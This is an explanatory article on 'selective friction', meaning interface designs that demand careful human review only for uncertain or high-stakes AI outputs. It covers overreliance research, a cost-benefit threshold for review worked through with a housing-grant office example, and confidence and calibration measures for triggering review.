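# Selective friction: asking for careful human review only where it pays off

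## What selective friction is and the problem it answers

Selective friction is a way of designing the software people use to review an AI system's output. The reviewer can accept most outputs with one click. When an output is uncertain, high-stakes or unusual, the reviewer must first wait, answer a question or commit to a view of their own. The design reserves careful thought for these cases because it takes time and effort. According to the theory psychologists call expected value of control, careful thought is worthwhile only when its expected benefit outweighs that time and effort.

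Suppose an office decides 1,000 housing grant applications a month. An AI system drafts every decision, and a staff member approves or changes each draft. Fifty of the drafts are wrong, and nobody in the office knows which ones. This example is invented, but the arrangement is common. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-assisted decisions under United Kingdom law, lists health care, criminal justice, hiring, welfare, immigration and credit among the fields where people now make decisions with the help of a model's predictions.

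### Why people sign wrong drafts

Staff in this office can make two kinds of mistake. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, as when a clerk signs one of the 50 wrong drafts. Under-reliance means rejecting a right one, as when a clerk overrules one of the 950 correct drafts. Under-reliance is easy to forget because the point of review seems to be catching the machine's mistakes. But a team that caught all 50 errors and spoiled one in nineteen of the correct drafts would still send out 50 wrong decisions, as many as a team that signed everything unread. Telling staff to be more suspicious of everything is therefore a poor remedy.

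Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, use "overreliance" mainly for cases where the AI is wrong and the person would have chosen better alone. This narrower sense is useful for judging remedies because some of the 50 wrong drafts will contain mistakes that no clerk could spot with the file at hand, however hard they tried.

Checking takes mental effort, which people avoid when they can. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found this preference across a large range of tasks and participants. Buçinca and colleagues draw on dual-process theory, which separates fast, habitual thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They argue that reviewers rarely think deliberately about each recommendation, and suggest that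 reviewers instead form a general opinion of how competent the system is and apply it to every case.

Designers of explainable AI attach reasons to each output so that people can see which outputs are badly reasoned. In several experiments, people given these explanations still followed wrong advice, and in some they followed it more. This may be because reviewers take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, regardless of its content.

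The general opinion in the office is well founded. A clerk who checks twenty drafts closely will find one error on average, so nineteen of the checks change nothing. Signing without reading is therefore hard to fault for any single file, but over a month it produces 50 wrong decisions, each affecting a different household.

Organizations usually answer this with a rule that a human reviews every decision. Legal and policy frameworks in the United Kingdom and abroad treat meaningful human involvement as a primary safeguard, as Sargeant and colleagues note, but a growing literature doubts that it works where reviewers lack training, time or context. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, says in the school's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that one practical problem is that overseers have many cases to get through on a tight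 schedule. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, the office needs about 167 hours for its 1,000 files, or a month of one person's working time. If it gives that person one forty-hour week, each file gets less than two and a half minutes. A human has then looked at every file, as the rule requires, but none has had a careful reading.

### Friction and cognitive forcing functions

Friction is a deliberate design element that makes reaching or accepting an AI output take more time or thought. The idea of slowing people down on purpose predates AI assistants, and one source is emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the emergency physician Pat Croskerry argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that clinicians could learn to watch their own reasoning and interrupt it. He described strategies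 at three levels: universal, generic and specific. The specific ones dealt with known pitfalls of diagnosis, so the approach was already somewhat selective.

Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) ranked forcing functions by strength in *Cognitive debiasing 2*. At the strong end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody can give one by mistake. Explicit "if this, then this" rules come next, and gentle encouragement is the weakest. Croskerry and his colleagues called correcting biased thinking "an inexact science" and noted that one test of cognitive forcing strategies had shown only minor effects. Those strategies also depend on clinicians remembering to apply them when rushed.

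Interface designers came to friction after years of removing every obstacle between a user and a result. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites Amazon's one-click purchase as a convenience that removes a useful pause, and the "Read before you post" prompt on the social network X as a pause that a company put back. *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions* (Cox, Gould and Cecchinato, 2016) had already named such pauses "microboundaries", small obstacles before an interaction that keep a person from rushing on and are meant to prompt the switch from System 1 to System 2.

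One of Cox and colleagues' examples is the lockout, in which the screen won't proceed for a short time. Lockouts keep people from clicking mindlessly through dialog boxes, but they have to be short, because people switch to another task during a long one. Cox and colleagues left open whether people get used to microboundaries they meet often, which is a serious omission for an office with 1,000 files a month.

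Buçinca and colleagues brought the medical and the interface traditions together for AI advice. A cognitive forcing function, in their usage, is a step at the moment of decision that disrupts quick, habitual judgment and makes the person think analytically. The software imposes the step, so nobody has to remember it. They showed participants pictures of meals and had them replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Three versions of the interface contained a forcing function, and each has an obvious counterpart in the grant office:

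- On demand: the suggestion stays hidden until the person clicks to see it. The clerk opens the file and has to request the draft.
- Update: the person decides alone, then sees the suggestion and may revise. The clerk records "grant" or "refuse" before the draft appears.
- Wait: the suggestion appears only after 30 seconds. The clerk has the file alone for half a minute.

Participants with forcing functions followed wrong advice less often than participants with ordinary explanations, and they liked least the versions that helped most.

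All three versions applied to every meal. This is blanket friction, which puts the same obstacle on every case, and most of the burden falls on cases that needed no attention. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 drafts adds up to eight hours and twenty minutes, of which nearly eight hours go to drafts that were right. The irritation can be as much of a drawback as the lost time. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants wrote with chatbots that had obstacles in the exchange itself. Every friction design raised mental demand, effort and frustration above the level of ordinary ChatGPT, and many raised the workload above that of writing without AI. Some participants put the extra effort into their own writing, but others found it an interference, and several doubted that the help they got was worth it.

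Researchers now also write about "designed" or "productive" friction. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a persistent problem with it, which is that a constraint that makes room for independent thought can also cause needless delay. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, add that badly designed or excessive friction can frustrate people and lead to habituation, so that they click through it out of habit. If friction slows and frustrates people and loses its effect with use, an office has reason to save it for the files where it might make a difference.

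### Selective friction and its neighbors

The term comes from *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposed "selective frictions" for people using language models. Its definition of friction, adapted from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, is a deliberate element that increases the time, effort or mental load of getting an AI output by prompting conscious thought about the task. In the paper's trial, users had to make an extra click to see the model's output on topics where a short quiz suggested that they knew more than the model. Sargeant and colleagues use the term for a yellow flag shown beside a prediction when the model is uncertain. Both designs use a trigger, meaning a signal and a threshold that together determine which cases get friction.

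Suppose the office installs a trigger that selects the 100 drafts the AI system is least sure about. Under selective friction, the clerk must record a decision on each of those 100 cases before the draft appears, and can approve the other 900 with a click. Under blanket friction, the clerk would have to record a decision first in all 1,000 cases. Two other designs use the same 100 cases differently, and people often confuse them with selective friction.

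Selective abstention withholds the AI's output on uncertain cases, so the clerk decides 100 files without a draft. Sargeant and colleagues compare this design with selective friction. Both measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain of one of two outcomes and 1 when it rates both as equally likely, and both take effect when entropy reaches a chosen threshold. Abstention then gives the person only the case, while friction also gives them the prediction and a warning. Abstention makes sense only if people decide uncertain cases better unaided than with an uncertain prediction, and Sargeant and colleagues think that assumption is often unwarranted.

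Experimental evidence shows that withholding an output has effects of its own. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a condition with three common causes that can occur together. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of the AI's predictions, including wrong ones, while the other saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of potentially harmful predictions. On the diagnoses at issue, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time without AI, 50 percent when they saw wrong predictions, and 55 percent when those predictions were withheld. The difference between 55 and 62 percent was not statistically significant.

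The kind of error changed more clearly. Clinicians failed to treat a condition that the patient had in 31 percent of cases without AI, 41 percent when they saw the wrong predictions, and 42 percent when those predictions were withheld. Abstention undid the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The experiment also favored abstention, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real trigger can do.

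The study does not show whether friction is the better design, because it had no group that saw the doubtful prediction together with a demand for care. It does show that a wrong draft influences the clerk who sees it, so friction has to be strong enough to overcome that influence. Having the clerk decide first is something of a compromise, since it withholds the draft briefly and then shows it.

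Selective friction also differs from a confidence score, the percentage that many systems print beside each output. Microsoft (2024), in a review of about 50 papers on overreliance, lists expressions of uncertainty and cognitive forcing functions as separate remedies. A score informs reviewers without requiring them to do anything, so a clerk can approve a draft marked "61 percent" with the same click as one marked "99 percent". Sargeant and colleagues also point out that people struggle to interpret such figures.

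The line between a confidence score and friction is less clear than the definitions suggest. In the meal experiment, one version of the interface showed the AI's confidence only when the AI was uncertain, and Buçinca and colleagues counted it among the ordinary designs, without forcing. The yellow flag in *Unequal Uncertainty* is nearly the same, except that Sargeant and colleagues assume decision-makers have been trained in what the flag means and why uncertainty matters. Without that training, or some step the clerk has to complete, a colored flag is a confidence score with two values. Such a flag is among the weakest forms of selective friction, and evidence that it failed to help is only weak evidence against designs that make the clerk do something.

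Whether the office should use selective friction depends on two questions. The first is whether friction on 100 chosen files corrects as many errors as friction on all 1,000, or enough of them to justify the hours it saves. The second is what happens to the errors that aren't flagged. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong drafts are among the 100 files that the trigger picks out. The other 20 are then among the 900 files that the clerk may approve with a click, and the clerk has a new reason to trust those files because the software seems to have already picked out the doubtful ones. Friction on the flagged files could instead make the clerk rely less on the software for the rest. Collins and colleagues found that people with friction on some topics consulted the model less even on a topic where friction never appeared.

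## When asking for effort pays: the cost-benefit rule

An office that wants to slow its clerks down on some drafts has to know which drafts are worth the time. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, set out a cost-benefit theory of how individuals decide how much mental effort to put into a task. The office can use the same kind of calculation to decide when to require a closer look.

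### The expected value of control

Cognitive control is the set of mental mechanisms that keep a person on a goal despite distractions or strong habits. The usual laboratory example is the Stroop task, in which participants see a color word such as GREEN printed in red and have to name the color of the type. People read the word automatically, so naming the color takes control. In the grant office, the automatic response is to approve a plausible draft.

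Shenhav and colleagues write the expected value of control, or EVC, as

EVC(signal, state) = sum over outcomes of [Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome)] − Cost(signal)

- The signal is a particular dose of control. It has an identity, meaning what the person concentrates on, and an intensity, meaning how hard.
- The state is the current situation, including how difficult the task is and how motivated the person is.
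- The outcomes are the things that could happen next, such as a correct response or an error. Pr is the probability of each one, given that dose of control in that situation.
- The value of an outcome is its immediate reward or loss plus a discounted share of whatever the person can go on to gain from there.
- The cost rises with intensity, and within limits people will put off goals or give up rewards to avoid it.

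A person who follows this formula picks the signal with the highest EVC. That signal is just strong enough for the task, because any extra control would take more effort than it was worth.

A clerk with a draft on the screen has two signals to choose from, signing it or reading the file closely, and two outcomes to care about, a right decision and a wrong one. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* gives the formula for this simpler case: the value of a correct response times its probability, plus the value of an error times its probability, minus the cost of the effort. Reading the file is therefore worthwhile when

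(rise in the chance of a right decision) × (value of a right decision − value of a wrong one) > cost of reading

Suppose the clerk knows that 5 percent of drafts are wrong and believes that a ten-minute reading would catch half of the errors and introduce no new ones. Reading then raises the chance of a right decision from 95 to 97.5 percent. If a wrong decision bothers the clerk as much as an extra hour of work would, the reading is worth a minute and a half of work but takes ten, so the clerk signs without reading. Reading would be worthwhile only if a wrong decision were at least as bad as 400 minutes of extra work.

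In the first weeks with a new system, the forward-looking part of the value term makes a check worth more than the errors it catches. A clerk who reads the first fifty drafts closely learns how often the system is wrong and can use that knowledge on every later file.

### What the clerk stands to lose and what the office stands to lose

Researchers on human-AI teams have put the same trade-off in terms of an AI system's confidence. In the model of Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, a person either accepts a recommendation or solves the task alone. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task costs λ in effort. A person who would be right with probability a should accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least

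a − λ/(1 + β)

Bansal and colleagues illustrate their model with a person who is always right (a = 1), an effort cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 1. The formula then gives 0.75, so even someone who never makes a mistake should accept an output that has a one in four chance of being wrong.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use nearly the same model and call the result a structural misalignment, because it leads people to defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are, even when they know exactly how accurate it is. That label fits only when the person who saves the effort isn't the one harmed by the error. If one person bears both the effort and the loss from mistakes, accepting the output is the better choice. In the grant office, the clerk saves ten minutes, while a household loses its grant and the office has to handle the appeal.

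*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to the AI and how hard to check the result. The worker and the institution each have their own benefit from success and loss from failure. In the paper's illustrative values, the gap between success and failure is 14 units for the worker and 26 for the institution, which gives the worker's effort only three-tenths of the weight that the worker does. With numbers like these, a worker who is poor at spotting errors, but neither lazy nor too trusting of the AI, can do best by handing over the task and never checking, although the institution would have been better off without the AI.

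In this model the worker's behavior also changes abruptly, because the payoff changes linearly with how often the worker delegates. The best choice is therefore to delegate always or never, and a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can separate a worker who checks from one who doesn't. A better AI system can leave the institution worse off with some workers, because they stop checking. Huang and colleagues derive these results mathematically and illustrate them briefly with real data, but they did not test experimentally whether workers behave this way.

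### The office's rule

The office can make the calculation for itself. For any draft, let

- p be the chance that the draft is wrong, which the office has to estimate, usually from the system's own confidence,
- c be the catch rate, the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong draft,
- h be the false-correction rate, the chance that a reviewer changes a right draft to a wrong one,
- L be the loss from a wrong final decision, and
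- k be the cost of the review.

If the clerk signs without review, the office expects to lose p × L. If the clerk reviews the draft, the office loses L whenever a wrong draft slips through, which has probability p(1 − c), and whenever the clerk spoils a right one, which has probability (1 − p)h. It also pays k. Review is worth demanding when

pL > p(1 − c)L + (1 − p)hL + k

Cancelling pL and dividing by L leaves

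pc − (1 − p)h > k/L

The left side is the number of errors that an average review removes, after subtracting the ones it creates. The right side is the price of the review, measured in wrong decisions. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (k/L + h)/(c + h)

Suppose k/L = 0.02, so that a ten-minute review costs a fiftieth as much as a wrong decision. Suppose also that reviewers catch half of the wrong drafts (c = 0.5) and spoil one correct draft in twenty (h = 0.05). The threshold is then 0.07/0.55, or about 12.7 percent. The average draft in the office has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, well below the threshold. If all 1,000 drafts were reviewed, the clerk would correct 25 of the 50 errors but introduce about 47 new ones, leaving the office with more than 70 wrong decisions after 167 hours of work.

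Reviewing only the 100 flagged drafts is worthwhile if 30 of them are wrong, as in the earlier example. It corrects 15 errors, creates three or four, and takes less than 17 hours. But the threshold applies to each draft, not to the batch. A flagged batch with an average error risk of 30 percent can contain drafts with a risk of only 8 percent, and the office gains by not reviewing those.

The threshold depends heavily on the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch. If they catch only one in ten (c = 0.1), the threshold rises to 0.07/0.15, or about 47 percent. Reviewing the 100 flagged drafts would correct three errors and create three or four, so the office would pay for 17 hours of work and end up slightly worse off.

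Higher stakes lower the threshold for review by making k/L smaller, but the threshold never falls below h/(c + h), which is about 9 percent when c is 0.5 and h is 0.05, and 33 percent when c is 0.1. If drafts are wrong less often than that, reviewers spoil more right drafts than they correct wrong ones, and higher stakes make both kinds of mistake more serious in the same proportion. An office that wants useful reviews of such high-stakes cases has to get better at reviewing, and reducing false corrections can be the quicker way. Cutting h from 5 percent to 1 percent, perhaps by asking for a colleague's agreement before a clerk overrules a draft, lowers the threshold from 12.7 to 5.9 percent if the extra step adds little to k. Raising the catch rate from 50 to 90 percent lowers it only to 7.4 percent.

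This floor exists because the rule charges the same loss L for both kinds of wrong decision. Suppose wrongly refusing a grant does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one, and a review costs a fiftieth of the smaller harm. When the draft says "refuse", missing an error does more harm than making a false correction, so the threshold drops to 2.7 percent. When the draft says "grant", the reverse is true, and the threshold rises to 36 percent. The office should then check nearly every refusal closely and let most approvals through.

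Doctors have for decades used a rule of the same form, which goes back to Pauker and Kassirer, to decide when a diagnostic test is worth doing. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* sets out its principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the test threshold, the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between ruling the disease out and testing for it. Human review is a test of whether a draft is wrong. The catch rate corresponds to the test's sensitivity, and the false-correction rate corresponds to the share of healthy people the test wrongly marks as ill. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that a test has a cost and makes sense only if the result may change the decision.

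Medicine also has an upper threshold, a probability of disease above which the doctor treats without testing. Similarly, an office draft can be so likely to be wrong that the clerk should decide the file without it, an approach called selective abstention.

The rule treats c and h as fixed, but they vary from case to case. A file that confuses the AI system may also confuse the clerk, so c may be lowest where p is highest. c also depends on whether the reviewer has anything to check the draft against. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that in many settings where people make decisions with AI support, they can't independently verify the output at the moment of decision, whereas chatbot users can quickly look up a fact elsewhere. If c is k/L or lower, the threshold is at least 100 percent, so no draft justifies a review.

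### How friction changes the clerk's choice

A clerk can apply the same formula to their own losses. Suppose the clerk loses a tenth as much as the office from a wrong decision, while the ten minutes count the same for both. The clerk's k/L is then 0.2, and their threshold is 0.25/0.55, or 45 percent. For drafts between 12.7 and 45 percent, the office wants a review but the clerk has no reason to do one. The flagged drafts, at 30 percent, fall in that range.

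From a plain flag, the clerk learns that this draft has a 30 percent chance of being wrong instead of the usual 5. Checking is worth the clerk's effort only when that chance exceeds 45 percent, so a clerk who fully believes the flag and follows the cost-benefit rule will still sign without checking. To change the outcome, the office has to give the clerk a greater stake in catching errors, make checking easier, or make some of the effort unavoidable.

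Audits, or a bonus for catching errors, would raise the clerk's stake. If the clerk felt a fifth of the office's loss instead of a tenth, the clerk's threshold would fall to 27 percent. Better software could shorten the review. If the screen showed the applicant's payslip beside the income figure in the draft, and reading took four minutes instead of ten, the threshold would fall to about 24 percent. With either change, the clerk would review a typical flagged draft without being required to.

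The forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested are compulsory. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that such functions work by making it take more time and effort to rely on the AI. A clerk who has to wait 30 seconds or record a decision first can no longer save that time by signing at once, so actually reviewing the file takes little more effort than pretending to. Software can enforce the wait and the recorded answer, but it can't make the clerk think, and a clerk with little enough at stake will type "grant" and move on. The chance of an error drops to about 2 percent on the other 900 drafts, so checking those is even less worthwhile.

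### Do people weigh the cost of checking AI?

The fullest evidence that they do comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran five experiments with 731 online participants in all. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, and people working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5 percent of the time, so participants had no strong reason to prefer the AI's answers or their own. The researchers gave no feedback on answers during the main task and never stated the AI's accuracy, to keep changes in trust from affecting the results.

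Participants overrelied on the AI more when its answers were harder to check. When the AI gave only its answer, they accepted wrong answers more often on 25-by-25 mazes than on 10-by-10 mazes. Drawing the AI's proposed route on the maze reduced overreliance on the 50-by-50 mazes, which took a lot of work to check without the route. It made no difference on the small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or on the medium ones, where they had expected it to help. When the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it, participants relied on wrong answers more. In an exploratory version, the software colored the route blue from the point where it passed through a wall, and overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

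People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for correct ones was larger. In the fourth experiment, 114 people worked on the largest mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong answers in the 50-cent half. In the fifth experiment, 76 participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits to have the explanation on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than a written one.

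These results fit the cost-benefit account well, and the bonus experiment is particularly useful because it changed the stakes without making the mazes harder or easier. But mazes are an easy case for explanations, because a wrong route always passed visibly through a wall and a participant who followed it was certain to find the error. A housing file has no equivalent visible sign of a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that their task was a low-stakes puzzle that some participants enjoyed, and that professionals may weigh costs and benefits differently.

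A later experiment by Andreas Butz and co-authors at LMU Munich found the opposite pattern. They gave 200 people decisions across a wide range of difficulty, with explanations that pointed to the features behind the AI's prediction. The explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for easy decisions, but the benefit disappeared as the decisions became harder. Both findings are compatible with the idea that people check when checking takes little effort, since a drawn route makes even a huge maze easy to check, while a list of features may not do the same for a hard judgment. But this interpretation was made after the results were known. Difficulty alone doesn't predict where explanations will help, and unless researchers measure the effort of checking separately, the theory can fit almost any result.

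Holstein and colleagues directly varied how participants were paid. Their 180 participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories, and for each one could take the AI's label or work it out themselves. One group earned six pence per correct answer. Another earned three pence per correct answer, plus three more for each photograph they solved on their own. A third earned three pence per correct answer, plus six more for each photograph they solved on their own, but only where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum was £1.80 in every group.

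The bonuses sharply reduced how often participants accepted the AI's label outright, from 51 percent of photographs without a bonus to 20 percent with the targeted bonus and 13 percent with a bonus on every photograph. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3 percent without a bonus, 65.3 percent with the targeted bonus and 63.2 percent with the bonus on every photograph. The targeted bonus helped most where people tend to beat the AI, raising accuracy there from about 50 to 57 percent, but it also increased mental load, and that group got through fewer photographs. Holstein and colleagues report that the overall differences in accuracy were statistically significant after they gave more weight to participants with more precise results. But a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people is very small, and another team would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied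 on it.

The bonus also led some people to pretend they had decided independently. When people could earn it on every photograph, they chose to solve the task alone and then gave the AI's label in 45 percent of answers, compared with 17 percent without a bonus. Some must have reached the same label on their own, but others wrote that they did it for the money. An office that pays its clerks for independent decisions should expect some of them to pretend too.

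Requiring more effort doesn't reliably make people more resistant to bad advice either. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that steered them toward certain choices. A warning at the moment of steering cut the share of these recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the share was 63.0 percent, not significantly different from either figure. With 150 people in five groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

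Few of these experiments observed checking directly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people respond to false AI output, notes that nearly every study measures reliance, but many don't measure verification. Vasconcelos and colleagues, for instance, counted how often people agreed with wrong answers and inferred their effort from that. Such data can't distinguish a participant who checked carefully and still got the maze wrong from one who didn't check.

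### From color words to case files

Shenhav and colleagues based their theory on the Stroop task, similar laboratory tasks and brain recordings. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (Frömer, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory's main prediction directly in three Stroop experiments with 21, 44 and 35 participants. Before each word, a cue told participants how much they could win and whether winning would depend on their performance or on a weighted coin flip. Frömer and colleagues call the second factor efficacy, meaning how much effort affects the reward.

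Participants gave correct answers faster when the reward was higher and when their effort counted, without becoming less accurate. The gains were 5 to 15 milliseconds in the first two experiments, and responses in the second took around 650 milliseconds. Brain recordings from the second experiment also supported the theory, because a signal that builds up before the word appears reflected the combination of reward and whether effort counted. Pupil size did not fit the prediction that it would also increase with reward and with how much effort counted.

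A clerk reviewing a case file is in a very different situation from the participants in the Stroop experiments. The participants knew the reward and the efficacy before every trial, worked for less than a second and then saw what they had won. The clerk reads for ten minutes, has to guess how likely the draft is to be wrong and how likely a reading is to reveal it, and may never learn the result. A clerk who overrates the system will skip checks that would have been worth the effort. Checking a file also involves actions, such as phoning the applicant's employer, that a theory about how hard people concentrate was not designed to describe. The direction of the effects probably carries over, since the maze experiments found the same effects of effort and reward in a task that involved checking an AI. But the theory can't be used to predict the probability of error at which a particular clerk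 will start to read.

The office's rule holds for any reviewer with a given c, h and k, whatever their psychology, but the catch rate depends on whether the reviewer makes the effort that the software requires. Frömer and colleagues point out that people put in more effort as a task gets harder only until effort stops helping, and then begin to give up. If the flagged drafts are the hardest files in the office, some clerks may reach that point on them, and a catch rate measured on ordinary files would be too high to use in the rule.

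## Flagging cases by the AI's confidence

If the grant office uses the AI system's own confidence to estimate each draft's chance of error, it will flag a wrong draft only when the system's confidence in that draft is lower than in most others.

### From a probability to a yellow flag

The trigger that Sargeant and colleagues describe works on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a household qualifies for a grant. It has four steps:

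1. The model estimates the probability p that the household qualifies. It drafts "grant" if p is above one half and "refuse" if p is below.
2. The software converts p into Shannon entropy, in bits: H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).
3. The software compares H(p) with a threshold, τ, that the office chose in advance.
4. If H(p) is at least τ, the clerk sees the draft with a yellow flag. Otherwise the clerk sees the draft alone.

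Suppose the office sets the threshold at 0.8 bits. Entropy reaches 0.8 at probabilities of about 0.24 and 0.76, so every draft between those values gets a flag. A household with a 70 percent chance of qualifying has an entropy of 0.88, and the clerk sees "grant" with a flag. At 90 percent the entropy is 0.47, and the clerk sees "grant" without one. A threshold of 0.8 bits doesn't mean 80 percent confidence, since a draft at 80 percent has an entropy of 0.72 and gets no flag.

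With only two outcomes, entropy gives no information beyond the probability. If the probabilities are accurate, a draft's chance of being wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the 0.8-bit threshold flags drafts with at least a 24 percent chance of being wrong. The office's review threshold of 12.7 percent corresponds to about 0.55 bits. Entropy is more useful when a case has several possible outcomes, because it condenses all their probabilities into one number.

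Entropy's symmetry is a drawback when one mistake does more harm than the other. In the earlier example, where a wrongful refusal did five times as much harm as a wrongful grant, the office had reason to review refusals above a 2.7 percent risk and grants above 36 percent. No single entropy threshold can do both, so the office would need a separate probability threshold for each kind of draft. Sargeant and colleagues leave the choice of τ to whoever deploys the system, because the right value depends on the field and the use.

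### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90 percent of the drafts it gives 90 percent confidence are right. Sargeant and colleagues assume that their model is calibrated over the population as a whole, but note that practitioners rarely check this and that neural networks can be accurate and still poorly calibrated.

Without calibration, the threshold doesn't match the risk of error the office intended. Suppose the system gives 90 percent confidence to 40 drafts, of which only 30 are right. Each draft has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, which gives an entropy of about 0.8 bits, enough for a flag. But the software calculates entropy from the 90 percent, gets 0.47 bits, and flags none of them. An underconfident system, by contrast, sends the clerk to check drafts that are almost always right.

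*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) describes two standard ways to measure calibration. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort outputs into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of outputs in its band. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better on both measures.

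A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful trigger. In the grant office, where 95 percent of drafts are right, a system that gave every draft 95 percent confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but the clerk wouldn't know which drafts to check. A trigger also needs confidence to be lower on wrong outputs than on right ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

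Recalibration can make an AI's confidence scores more accurate without improving how they rank its outputs. One common method, Platt scaling, fits a two-parameter correction to the scores using a sample of outputs that people have already checked. The correction can bring 90 percent down to 75, but a draft that ranked below another still ranks below it. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that a deployer who always reviews a fixed number of the least confident outputs will pick the same ones before and after such a correction. So an office that flags its 100 least confident drafts every month doesn't need calibration to choose them, but it does need calibration to decide whether 100 is the right number, because the cost-benefit rule compares the actual probability of error with the cost of a review.

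Language models are often poorly calibrated when they state their confidence, and the size of the error depends on the task. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of 0.48 on logic problems when it gave its confidence before solving them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 0.34 before solving them and 0.47 afterwards, so working through the problems made it more overconfident. Both models were better calibrated on trivia.

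Results on other tasks are more encouraging. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. According to the same paper, it would be unsafe to trust every answer that most models give at the top level of confidence, although GPT-5.2 was off by less than 0.01 there. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.94 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and at only 0.48 for the others. However, on a test with graded levels of difficulty, overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. This is a serious fault in a trigger for human review, which is supposed to find the hard cases.

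A newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, scored 0.367, worse than Google's older 2.5 models. An office that switches to a newer and cheaper model would have to measure the new model's calibration before keeping the old threshold.

### Confidence signals for language models

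A model that chooses between "grant" and "refuse" produces a probability for each, but a language model's probabilities describe which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. Researchers therefore have to derive a measure of confidence in the answer as a whole. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort the methods into generation probabilities, self-reports and agreement between repeated answers. Another option is to train a separate model to predict errors.

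- **Token probabilities.** The software averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or takes the lowest one. This costs almost nothing, because the model calculates them anyway.
- **Disagreement between repeated answers.** The software asks the same question several times and compares the answers. One version, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same and calculates the entropy of the groups. The cost is several extra answers for every question.
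- **Stated confidence.** The model gives a percentage with its answer. In a variant called P(True), the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the reply "true".
- **A separate model.** Researchers train a second, usually small, model on outputs known to be right or wrong. Often this is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing or rereading an answer. Training requires labeled examples, and a probe of the model's own activations requires access that commercial services seldom give.

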